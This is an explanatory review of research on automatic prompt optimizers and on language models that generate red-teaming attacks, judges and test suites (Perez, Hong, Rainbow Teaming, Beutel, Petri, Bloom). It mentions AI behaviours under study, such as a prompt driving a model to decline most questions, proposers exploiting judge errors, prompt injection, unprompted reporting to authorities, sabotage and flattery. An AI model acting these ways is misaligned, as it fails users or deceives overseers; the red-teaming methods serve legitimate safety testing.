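*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* found no advantage for machine-written prompts. Its hand-designed prompts for GPT-4o-mini averaged 74.5% on six benchmarks, while prompts optimized on 100, 200 and 300 examples averaged 74.1%, 74.3% and 74.0%. These gaps amount to three to six answers out of 1,200 test questions.

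The same examples helped more when the researchers put them directly in the prompt. A fixed set of examples raised the average to between 76.9% and 77.8%, and choosing the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300 raised it to 78.3%. Even these gains are uncertain, because the best configuration did not differ significantly from the runner-up on any benchmark. The optimizer was limited to three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini writing prompts for itself. The hand-designed prompts already set strict rules for the form of the answer, which may have left less room for easy improvement.

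An optimizer needs correct answers to score against, but people often have few. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) studied people who wrote prompts to sort data into five classes, starting with no correct labels. The researchers then tried four DSPy optimizers on the participants' prompts, using the labels participants had produced along the way. They suggest that these labels were too few for DSPy to work effectively. A person with few labels can still read some outputs and notice that they look wrong.

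Optimizers do well when the starting prompt has little detail and there are many labelled examples, but they add little to a prompt that already specifies the task well. These results don't show how optimizers compare with an expert's best effort. A fair comparison would give both the same target model, examples and number of trials, and would include many experts and tasks. The case study in *The Prompt Report* comes closest, but it has only one expert and two models.

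### The "No comment" problem

A prompt can also score well and be useless. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. One classifier grades whether each answer is true, and another grades whether it is informative. Zhou and colleagues had InstructGPT propose 200 instructions and ranked them on 100 of the questions by truth, by informativeness, and by the share of answers that were both. They then tested the ten best from each ranking on the remaining 717 questions.

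The instruction that scored highest for truthfulness was to answer reporters' questions truthfully but refuse any that seemed irrelevant. With this instruction, 95% of the model's answers were true and 22% were informative. Another instruction in the top ten was to say "no comment" when declining to answer, which counts as true because it contains no false claim.

Only 17% of the answers under the top instruction were both true and informative. By subtraction, about 78% were true but uninformative. The instruction did have one benefit. When the model gave an informative answer, it was right about 77% of the time (17 out of 22), compared with about 53% (43 out of 81) under the instruction that scored highest for informativeness. The model may simply have declined the harder questions, but that is desirable for some uses.

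Still, few people who want a truthful assistant would want one that leaves nearly four in five questions unanswered. A person writing the prompt would take this for granted, but the search used a score that measured only truthfulness, so it did not penalize refusals.

Ranking instructions by truth and informativeness together removes the problem. The best instructions then gave answers that were both true and informative 44% of the time, compared with about 30% for the human-written prompt, but the share of true answers fell to between 61% and 72%. Zhou and colleagues warn that nobody had chosen the human prompt carefully, and that their search used some of the benchmark's own questions, so the results cannot be compared with ordinary TruthfulQA scores.

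### Requirements outside the score

Most prompts contain several requirements, but a score function usually measures only one of them. An optimizer that can rewrite the whole prompt might raise the score while breaking the other requirements. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested this with GEPA, TextGrad and MIPROv2. They recorded their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the target model.

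The most revealing of their three tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one paragraph. The starting prompt consisted of a short description and four requirements:

- Reply with a single JSON object (a format that other programs can read) and nothing else.
- Cite the titles of the paragraphs that support the answer.
- Write "UNANSWERABLE" if the paragraphs don't contain the answer.
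- Keep the answer to 20 words or fewer.

The optimizers received only one score, *exact match*, which is the share of answerable questions where the answer matched the expected one. Simple code checked the four requirements separately. For each requirement, Han and Kim counted the test items that met it only under the starting prompt, subtracted those that met it only under the optimized one, and divided by the number of items. They call the result *net regression*.

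Exact match rose from 19.3% to 53.6% with GEPA, 51.7% with TextGrad and 40.6% with MIPROv2. But net regression in valid citations was 22.3, 10.7 and 41.6 points respectively. More answers exceeded the length limit, and the target declined fewer of the unanswerable questions. All three optimizers broke requirements they were not scored on, by the criterion Han and Kim fixed in advance.

However, violations of quite different requirements rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim had capped responses at 200 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The optimized prompts led the target model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and in 14% to 47% of responses the cap cut the response off before the object appeared. Every unreadable response in the study was exactly 200 tokens long. A response without a JSON object counted as breaking every requirement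 about content, and such responses accounted for 98.4% of the new citation violations.

Han and Kim then ran the same prompts again with a cap of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
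| No readable answer, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations, 200 tokens | – | 22.3 points | 41.6 points | 10.7 points |
| Net regression in citations, 1,024 tokens | – | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |

A negative figure means the optimized prompt led to fewer violations. With the larger cap, net regression for answer length and for declining unanswerable questions stayed within about half a point of zero. MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimizer to the strongest, because its prompts produced the most reasoning and the smaller cap had hurt them most.

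Optimization did hurt compliance with one requirement, that the response contain only a JSON object. With the larger cap, between 26% and 62% of responses under the optimized prompts put reasoning before the object, although the prompt still asked for the object alone. On the two question-answering tasks, optimization kept the key phrase of a requirement in 61 of 63 checks. The starting prompt hadn't done well on format either, since the target usually wrapped the object in code-formatting marks. A program can easily strip those marks, but one that expects pure JSON will fail when reasoning comes first. Exact-match scores didn't reflect this problem because the scoring code looked for the first JSON object anywhere in the response.

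On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the exact-match score rose from 35% to between 72% and 78%, and the target model became slightly better at declining unanswerable questions. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, the starting prompt already scored 90.8%, and the optimizers barely changed the score.

Han and Kim did not originally plan to use the larger cap or analyze truncated responses. Their study also covers only one target model, and each run could call it at most 500 times, a much smaller budget than the optimizers' developers used. They acknowledge that they would have missed small effects. Still, they have strong evidence that truncation caused most of the apparent damage on HotpotQA, because raising the cap alone removed it.

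Simple safeguards did not solve the format problem either. One filter rejected any candidate that showed a net regression on validation questions. Under the 200-token cap, it rejected all 21 HotpotQA candidates, which eliminated the entire gain in accuracy. Another version gave a score of zero to any response that broke a requirement. This produced far more valid JSON with GEPA and TextGrad but lowered their exact-match scores by 6 and 14 points, respectively, while MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt. Optimizing for several goals is hard in other settings too. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Darshan and Divekar of prompts for judge models, in which optimizing for several criteria failed to improve on the starting prompt in six of ten configurations.

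The large gains on HotpotQA were measured against a plain prompt with one sentence for each requirement. A skilled writer might well have guessed that the target model would do better if it reasoned before answering, and might have asked for the reasoning inside the JSON object, where it would do no harm. The writer would probably also have kept the prompt short. Han and Kim mention another 2026 study, *PrefPO*, which found that existing optimizers produced prompts that were up to 14.7 times their original length or very repetitive.

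### Does optimization change which model looks best?

Benchmarks usually give every model the same prompt. If each model works best with a different prompt, the ranking may mislead someone who plans to optimize the prompt after choosing a model. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tested five anonymized models from 2024 on three public datasets and five from the software company SAP. They ranked the models with a common prompt, used TextGrad to optimize the instruction for each model, and ranked them again.

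To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of models that keep their order and D is the number that swap. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Five models make ten pairs, so if seven keep their order and three swap, tau is 0.4. The average over the eight datasets was 0.23, which means that roughly six pairs in ten kept their order. When the researchers used MIPRO to optimize both instructions and examples on the three public datasets, the average was 0.36.

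The ranking changed most on a set of questions in which the model plays a product consultant. The model that had ranked first fell to last, from 68.2% to 64.9%, and the one that had ranked fourth rose to first, from 60.5% to 71.3%. On other datasets, a single model had scored much lower with the common prompt. One model rose from 66.4% to 96.8% on OpenbookQA, a science quiz, and another rose from 24.6% to 73.1% at extracting data from delivery notes.

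Jumps of 30 or 50 points are too large to be luck, but many of the changes in rank could be. After optimization, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% on OpenbookQA, so their order there means little. The consultant test had only 74 questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. For one of the SAP datasets, the researchers tested on all 56 examples, including those they had used for optimization. They ran each optimization only once, so nobody knows how much the rankings would change if they repeated it.

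Some of the improvement had little to do with ability. On GSM8K, the scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer. One model correctly worked out that 91 trees were left, but ended its response with "after 10 years", so the program recorded its answer as 10. The optimized prompt included an instruction to highlight the final answer at the end. With that prompt, the model's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 93.0%, which moved the model from joint third to first.

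Whether this makes the new ranking better depends on its purpose. If a company needs software to read a model's answers, the layout of those answers matters, and it makes sense to optimize each model's prompt before choosing a model. For finding out which model is better at arithmetic, it is better to fix the scoring program.

### How many people use optimizers?

Few teams with a deployed system seem to use an optimizer. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build *agents*, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. The responses, collected between July and October 2025, covered 53 agents in production or pilot use. Of these, 9% used a prompt optimizer, 34% relied on prompts people wrote by hand, and 45% relied on prompts people drafted with a language model's help. The researchers also interviewed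 20 teams, only one of which had explored automated optimization.

These figures are rough because nine percent of 53 is only about five systems, and the researchers recruited respondents largely through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks. Practice may also have changed since the survey.

The teams told the interviewers that they preferred controllable, interpretable methods that let them make changes quickly. Pan and colleagues speculate that optimizers would add engineering work. Their other findings suggest a more basic obstacle, the lack of benchmarks. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of tasks with expected outputs, and instead compared versions on live users or relied on feedback from users and experts. An optimizer needs such a set to score candidate prompts, and building one can take months of expert labelling in fields such as insurance approval. Some teams also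 kept old models running because newer ones would break prompts and tests built around the old models' behaviour. Fitting a prompt closely to one model could make this problem worse.

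## How are language models used to generate tests that make other models fail?

Unlike a prompt optimizer, a search for failures doesn't need known answers, as long as a judge labels the responses. The only other requirement is inputs, and a language model can write hundreds of thousands of them.

### The first large experiment

In 2022 Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, tested a chatbot built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They used Gopher with a different prompt to write the test questions. They also trained a much smaller version of Gopher on labelled conversations between chatbots and people trying to provoke them, and used it to estimate the probability that each reply was offensive. A reply counted as a failure if that probability was 50% or more.

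The researchers generated questions in four ways:

- *Zero-shot generation.* Gopher receives the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and continues the list. It gets no examples and no extra training.
- *Few-shot generation.* The prompt also contains five earlier questions, drawn at random but with a strong preference for those that led to offensive replies.
- *Supervised learning.* The researchers train Gopher further on the zero-shot questions that succeeded, so that it writes more like them.
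- *Reinforcement learning.* Gopher writes a question and receives a reward that rises with the judge's score for the reply. Training then makes well-rewarded questions more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model is meant to stop it from writing one question for ever.

Zero-shot generation produced 500,000 different questions without anyone having to write them. Only 3.7% drew an offensive reply, but that amounted to 18,444 failures.

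To measure diversity, the researchers used Self-BLEU, which compares the word sequences in each question with those in the other questions from the same method. A higher score means more repetition. They compared the results with 2,598 opening questions that paid adversaries had written for an existing dataset:

| Source of questions | Drew an offensive reply | Self-BLEU | Were offensive themselves |
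|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Paid adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

With the strong penalty, the machine's questions were about as effective and as varied as the human ones. The comparison favours the machine, though, because the human adversaries had written their questions for other chatbots and as the start of a longer conversation, while the machine had been trained by reinforcement learning against this one. The two sets of questions also tested partly different things. More than a third of the human questions were offensive themselves, and those mostly showed how the chatbot handles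 rudeness. The machine more often found polite questions that drew an offensive answer.

A smaller proposer model, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher with few-shot prompts, reached 13.4% with a Self-BLEU of 33.7, surprisingly beating the adversaries on both measures. However, this result required the strongest preference for earlier successes, and at that setting 36% of its questions were offensive, about the same share as the adversaries'.

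For some harms, a few lines of code can replace the judge. Perez and colleagues searched the replies to their 500,000 questions for runs of 13 words that also occurred in Gopher's training data, and found them in 1,709 replies. They also changed the heading of the list so that Gopher wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. The chatbot gave a phone number in 3,206 replies, and 479 of the numbers were in its training data. Some belonged to real people, and others were helplines that the chatbot cited in the wrong context. The researchers typically took a few minutes to find a heading that tests for a new behaviour.

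### Why rewarding success alone narrows the search

In the table, the methods that succeed more often also produce more repetitive questions. With the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because Gopher had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which often led to an offensive reply. This is *mode collapse*, the tendency of a proposer model to repeat a few successful patterns.

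It follows directly from the objective. Let π(x) be the probability that the proposer writes test case x, and R(x) the average score of the target's responses to it. Training on success alone maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(x) · R(x)

This is a weighted average of the scores, so it can't exceed the highest score, and it equals the highest score only if the proposer never writes anything that scores lower. If one question succeeds 95% of the time and a completely different one succeeds 94% of the time, a proposer that writes only the first gets an average reward of 0.95, while one that alternates gets 0.945, so variety lowers its reward. If both questions succeed 95% of the time, alternating doesn't change the average reward, and training tends to reinforce whichever question the proposer happened to find first.

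The penalty for drifting changes the objective to

J(π) = Σ π(x) · R(x) − β · D(π, π₀)

where D measures how far the proposer has moved from the original model π₀ (its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets the strength of the penalty. A standard result gives the best possible proposer for this objective: π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β). The original model's variety survives, but each test case is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β at 0.001, a value that later researchers used, an advantage of just 0.01 in the score makes a test case e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to its rival. A larger β preserves more variety, but it also ties the proposer to what the original model would have written, and that model may be a poor tester.

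A tester's success rate doesn't measure how many different faults the tester finds. Suppose two testers each send a chatbot 1,000 questions. Tester A gets 1,000 offensive replies, all to rewordings of one question, while Tester B gets 50, to questions of 20 different kinds. A's success rate is 100% and B's is 5%, but A has found one fault and B has found 20.

If the reward shrinks with repetition, the same results produce the opposite ranking. The first success of a kind now earns 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Tester A earns 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000, which is about 7.5 points. If B succeeded three times with ten kinds and twice with the other ten, B earns 33.3 points.

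### Rewarding novelty

That scoring rule requires someone to say in advance what the kinds are. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, avoided this by comparing each new test case with everything the proposer had already written during training. They borrowed the idea from research on "curiosity" in reinforcement learning, where a program earns extra reward for reaching situations it has not met before. Their objective is the average of

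R(y) − β · D(π, π₀) − λ · log π(x) + Σ λᵢ · Bᵢ(x)

Here R(y) is the judge's score for the response y. The term with log π(x) is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the proposer for being less predictable. Each Bᵢ is a novelty reward, equal to minus the similarity between x and the earlier test cases, and each λ is a weight. One novelty reward uses Self-BLEU to measure shared word sequences. The other compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so it can also detect rewordings that share few words with the original.

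The novelty terms prevent any test case from staying the best for long. Suppose an old pattern scores 0.95 with the judge and has a similarity of 0.8 to earlier test cases, while a new one scores 0.90 and has a similarity of 0.1. If similarity has a weight of 1, the old pattern's value is 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 and the new one's is 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.80. As the proposer repeats the new pattern, its similarity to earlier test cases rises and its value falls.

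Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 137 million parameters, to write the test cases. Each method generated 120,000 test cases against OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In four runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 distinct test cases whose responses scored above 0.9 for toxicity. With the novelty rewards, the number was about 50,000.

The researchers also tried simpler remedies, including several strengths of the drift penalty and higher temperatures, but none matched the novelty rewards on both success and diversity. The entropy bonus on its own did little, probably because it doesn't take earlier outputs into account, so a proposer can keep choosing at random among the same few patterns. The reward weights also need careful tuning, since too much weight on novelty lowers the proposer's success rate.

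The easiest way for a proposer to earn a novelty reward is to add irrelevant words or write nonsense, so Hong and colleagues added a penalty for gibberish. Even so, their proposer sometimes exploited one target's tendency to continue unfinished sentences. *DiveR-CT* (2024), which presents another method for diverse red teaming, reports that novelty rewards based on past test cases raise diversity at first but lose their effect as optimization continues. One possible reason is that if the reward depends on average similarity to 40,000 earlier test cases, a hundred more of the same kind hardly change the average.

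### A grid with a place for each kind of failure

Another approach is to decide on the kinds in advance and make the search fill every one. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, drew up a grid with ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, the best found so far for that combination. The search repeats five steps:

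1. It picks a prompt at random from the grid, and a different cell to fill, with a preference for cells whose current prompt is weak.
2. A proposer model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, first changing the risk category and then the style.
3. A filter discards the result if it shares too much wording with the original.
4. The target model responds to the new prompt.
5. A judge compares this response with the response to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that led to the less safe response keeps the cell.

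A successful prompt in one cell therefore can't displace prompts in other cells, but it can serve as a starting point for them, because a prompt that works for one category may need only small changes to work for another. The search did worse when the researchers made the proposer start from scratch each time, or rewrite prompts only within their own cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe responses from small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open models of 2023 and 2024. The figure was 98% for two other open models. These rates cannot be compared with the 3.7% that Perez and colleagues reported, because Perez and colleagues counted every question they generated, while Samvelyan and colleagues counted only the 100 prompts that survived selection.

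A grid alone does not guarantee variety, because its categories overlap and one versatile prompt can spread across many cells. Removing the wording filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means complete repetition. The filter was a fairly mild restriction, rejecting about a quarter of the rewritten prompts, yet it made the prompts much more varied.

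The researchers then trained Llama 2 on 1,200 prompts that had worked against it, each paired with a safe refusal. On 300 other prompts from the earlier searches, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran a new search against the retrained model, however, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. The model had improved a great deal, but the fixed set of tests greatly overstated its safety against a tester that could adapt.

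Keeping only one prompt per cell is also a limit, since a cell such as "fraud by role play" can contain many distinct failures. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold of 0.6, again with a filter against shared wording. This gives developers more training material, but it also brings back the problem of the two testers, because a large total may come from a few crowded cells. Reports therefore still need to give the number of filled cells alongside the number of prompts.

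### Starting from a detailed list of risks

Ten categories are coarse. "Fraud", for example, covers fake invoices, romance scams and insurance claims, and a model may refuse to help with one but not another. A tester can instead start from a *taxonomy*, a list of risks divided into ever narrower ones, and have a model write tests for each of the narrowest entries. The clearest example in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, by Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari of Infosys (2026), is S-Eval, which has eight broad dimensions and more than 100 narrower risks, with tests in two languages. The review also describes ASTRAL, which uses retrieved documents to help generate tests that meet preset coverage targets, and has a language model judge the responses. ASTRAL found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test suites did.

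With 100 narrow risks, ten styles and five tests for each combination, this design produces 5,000 tests, 50 for each risk regardless of how often that risk leads to failures. This prevents mode collapse across risks, although the 50 tests for one risk may still resemble each other. The suite will contain no tests for harms missing from the taxonomy.

Perez and colleagues used the language model Gopher to expand a list of 31 groups of people, such as religious and ethnic ones, so that they could test which groups the chatbot insulted most. They gave Gopher examples from the list, and it wrote 10,000 more names. It also wrote 100,000 question templates into which any group could be inserted. The researchers found that the chatbot was ruder about white men than about Sufi Muslims, for instance, and suspected that its prompt, which asked for inclusiveness, had made it overcorrect. The expanded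 list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so a person had to review it.

The main weakness of tests written from a list is that they are not adapted to the target model. They cover a great deal, but most of them expose no failures.

### Goals with their own rewards

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method meant to combine the variety of a list with the success of reinforcement learning. First, a language model writes many goals, each with a criterion for success. For example, one harmless goal was to get the target to urge the user to exercise daily, and the criterion was whether the response did so. Then reinforcement learning trains a proposer to achieve whichever goal it is given. A general judge would reward any unsafe response, so the proposer could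 use the same successful trick every time. When each goal has its own criterion, a response that satisfies one goal gets no reward for another.

Even with different goals, the proposer tended to use the same style of attack. The researchers therefore let it make several attempts at each goal and rewarded each new attempt for being unlike the earlier ones:

R_div = 1 − max sim(new attempt, earlier attempt)

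The maximum matters because it measures the new attempt's similarity to the closest earlier one, while a close copy of one attempt could still have a low average similarity to all of them. Before measuring similarity, the researchers also removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that what remained mostly reflected style.

The full reward multiplies four numbers: success, similarity to an example attack for that goal, difference from earlier attempts, and a length penalty that discourages padding. Because the numbers are multiplied, a very low value for success or difference lowers the whole reward. If the researchers had added them instead, the proposer could have made up for repeating earlier attempts with a high success score.

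They tested this on GPT-4 Turbo with proposers about the size of GPT-3.5. In one experiment the aim was to draw unsafe responses for 654 goals that the proposer had not seen in training, with ten attempts at each. The success rate is the share of attempts that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, and higher diversity scores mean more variety:

| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
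|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer without reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards, after Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, trained on several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with the reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The second row shows almost pure mode collapse. Beutel and colleagues also examined the attacks and found that those from the novelty method seemed fairly uniform to a human reader, even where the diversity score was respectable. Results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the novelty method, which had a spread of 42 points in either direction.

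However, the new method's proposer mostly found ways to trigger the moderation classifier, which supplied half of the success reward, regardless of the goal it was given. When the researchers judged each response by the criterion for its own goal, the success rate was 15% for the version trained on single attempts and 3% for the versions trained on several. Most of the extra variety seems to have come from the requirement to stay close to the example attack.

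This problem did not arise in their other experiment, where the goal's criterion was the only judge. The task was *prompt injection*, in which an instruction hidden in a web page or a tool's output diverts the target from what its user asked for. No general judge can detect this, because replying in rhyme, for example, is a failure only if the user didn't ask for it. The untrained proposer succeeded in 2% of attempts, while the trained versions succeeded in 32% to 42%, with nearly as much overall diversity.

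### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

Judges make mistakes even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Perez and colleagues noticed that their classifier flagged the proposer's questions as offensive 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies. A human adversary had always spoken first in its training conversations, so it had learned to associate odd-numbered turns with offensive text. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question, making the question the second turn, the number of questions flagged as offensive fell by a factor of 3.5.

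Different judges can also produce very different success rates. Samvelyan and colleagues wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. The benchmark's own classifier counted 8 successes, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, counted 66. In a separate test on cybersecurity, an automatic judge rated every prompt in the grid a success against all four target models. Human experts put the success rate at 94% and 92% for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones.

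Such errors matter more in a search, because it selects for high scores and an error can produce a high score as easily as a real failure can. The effect grows as the target model gets safer. Suppose there are a million possible questions, 10,000 of them draw toxic replies, and the judge recognizes all of these but also flags one harmless reply in a thousand. It flags about 11,000 replies, of which 91% are toxic. If the developers improve the model until only 100 questions draw toxic replies, the same judge flags about 1,100, of which 9% are toxic. A proposer rewarded by this judge will mostly learn to produce false alarms, though its measured success rate may be excellent.

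Something like this seems to have happened when Hong and colleagues applied their method to the chat version of Llama 2. Its developers had reported that a particular classifier found no toxic responses from it on a standard test. The search found 196 prompts whose responses the same classifier rated as toxic. One prompt was a question about how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. Llama 2 answered politely that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient, and the classifier gave this a toxicity of 0.9871. Another reply, which scored 0.67, said that the question of how many dogs can be in a litter makes no sense and that the answer is zero.

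These answers are bad but hardly toxic. In almost all the paper's examples, Llama 2 thanks the user and then objects that the question is mistaken. This is probably because the researchers instructed Llama 2, before each question, to explain when a question doesn't make sense. The proposer apparently found questions that set off this stock objection, and the classifier mislabeled the objection as toxic. Perhaps a classifier trained on hate speech confuses sentences about what cats or children can't do with sentences that demean a group of people. One reply, which denied that a Chinese cook has a personal life, does come close to demeaning a group. If the printed examples are typical, the search found that Llama 2 tends to reject sensible questions, but recorded this fault as toxicity, which is more serious.

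The paper also reports a small comparison with people. Sixteen participants, the researchers and their colleagues, each spent five minutes trying to get a toxic response from Llama 2. They made 100 attempts, and no response scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence of the strength of automated red teaming.

The numbers are too small to support that. The researchers say they kept the set-up of their earlier experiments, in which each method generated 40,000 test cases. If so, about one machine-written test case in 200 succeeded, and a random sample of 100 of them would have had a 61% chance of containing no successes. The human result of zero is therefore no worse than the machine would often have achieved with as few attempts.

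The measure is a bigger problem than the sample. Participants trying to draw toxic replies were unlikely to ask about friendship with a cat. The proposer received a score after each attempt and adapted to whatever raised it, over tens of thousands of attempts. So the comparison shows that the search was better at finding inputs with a high classifier score. To find out whether it was also better at finding toxic replies, people would have to read the responses from both sides without knowing which side each came from.

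Hong and colleagues checked for this kind of error, but with a different target, Dolly, which was an easy one because its developers had not trained it to avoid toxic replies. The judge's scores correlated strongly with those of two other toxicity classifiers (0.95 and 0.92). Classifiers with similar training may make the same mistakes, however, so the comparison with GPT-4 on thousands of responses is more informative. The judge labeled 44.5% of the responses toxic, and GPT-4 agreed on only 53% of those, or about 23.6% of all responses. The paper reports the judge's precision, which should equal that 53%, as 0.71. In the paper's breakdown, 0.71 matches the share of responses GPT-4 considered harmless that the judge also labeled harmless.

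Testers can reduce the problem by using one judge for the search and another for the final count. Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama 2 to choose between responses during the search and GPT-4 to measure success. On a sample of 100, GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (83%). Samvelyan and colleagues also preferred a judge that compares two responses to one that gives a score, because a search can reach the maximum score, after which the score no longer distinguishes better prompts from worse ones. Beutel and colleagues saw some signs that narrow criteria are harder to exploit than general ones, but they call the evidence anecdotal and the problem open.

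A second judge or a human reader can remove false alarms from the results but cannot restore failures that the first judge missed. If the first judge never flags a certain kind of harmful reply, the questions that lead to it earn no reward, and training steers the proposer away from them. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold at which a reply counts as harmful and accepting more false alarms. That helps only if the judge scores the missed replies at least slightly higher than harmless ones.

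## Can a model write a whole test suite that is valid and hard enough?

A search for failures can succeed even if most attempts find nothing, but every item in a test suite counts towards the score. If one expected answer in ten is wrong, a perfect model scores only 90%. If the items are too easy, all models score close to 100% and their ranking is mostly luck.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) examined whether a language model could write evaluation data with few errors for a variety of new behaviours. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) consider such tests cheap and easy to replicate but hard to interpret, because they are written without a fixed structure. Later systems add structure by dividing the work into steps.

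### From a description to a suite

Suppose an online shop wants to test whether its chatbot follows the returns policy. A typical pipeline looks like this:

1. *Describe.* A person writes down the behaviour to test, here that the chatbot accepts returns for 30 days and must look up the order date first.
2. *Write scenarios.* The proposer model lists situations, such as a customer on day 31 or one who has lost the receipt, and turns them into test inputs.
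3. *Overgenerate.* It writes several drafts for each situation.
4. *Filter.* A model checks each draft against one requirement at a time, for instance whether the policy settles the case at all. The program keeps a draft that passes every check.
5. *Check the answers.* A person or a model confirms what the chatbot should do.
6. *Run.* The target model responds to each input.
7. *Judge.* A program or a judge model marks the responses.

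Writing more drafts does not make the suite more valid. Suppose 40% of drafts are valid, and the filter passes 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the others. Out of 100 drafts, it passes 32 valid and 12 invalid ones, so 73% of those that pass are valid. Writing eight drafts per situation gives a 99% chance that at least one passes, but the draft the program keeps still has a 73% chance of being valid, however many drafts it chose from. A second filter with the same error rates would raise that chance to 91% if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, but two checks by the same model probably share some mistakes.

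Checking the answers is the hardest step to automate, since a model that can reliably answer every question will also find the suite easy. One solution is to show the model writing the questions something that the model being tested won't see, such as a document containing the answer. Another is to fix the answer first and have the model write a question to match. In tests for flattery or deception, a judge instead checks responses against a description of the behaviour.

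### Suites for measuring behaviour: Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that automates the later steps and leaves the first ones partly to people. Researchers write *seed instructions*, each outlining a scenario. An *auditor* model plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target model uses, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions. In one scenario, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth management firm who wants investment advice, and the target finds a file saying that from tomorrow its instructions will favour risky investments for all clients. The first release came with 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic ran on 14 models.

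Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at writing variations on a person's idea. The auditor could also spoil a valid scenario. One set of tests checked whether the target would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. When the target only told the user about the problem, the auditor sometimes asked whether any authorities should know. If the target then contacted the authorities, it was following the auditor's suggestion, so the test no longer measured initiative. The developers partly fixed this with clearer instructions to the auditor.

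For the judge, Anthropic reported agreement between models rather than agreement with people. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same n things. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a thing's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, so even a judge's agreement with itself was imperfect. Anthropic advises users to calibrate the judge on transcripts they have read themselves.

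*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to write the scenarios. The user describes one behaviour and may add example transcripts. Bloom works in four stages. In *understanding*, a model writes a detailed account of the behaviour and how it might appear. In *ideation*, it invents scenarios, including the simulated user and the target's standing instructions. In *rollout*, a model plays out each scenario with the target. In *judgment*, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The *elicitation rate* is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. It took the researchers a few days to build suites for four behaviours, including flattery of deluded users and sabotage, and run them on 16 models.

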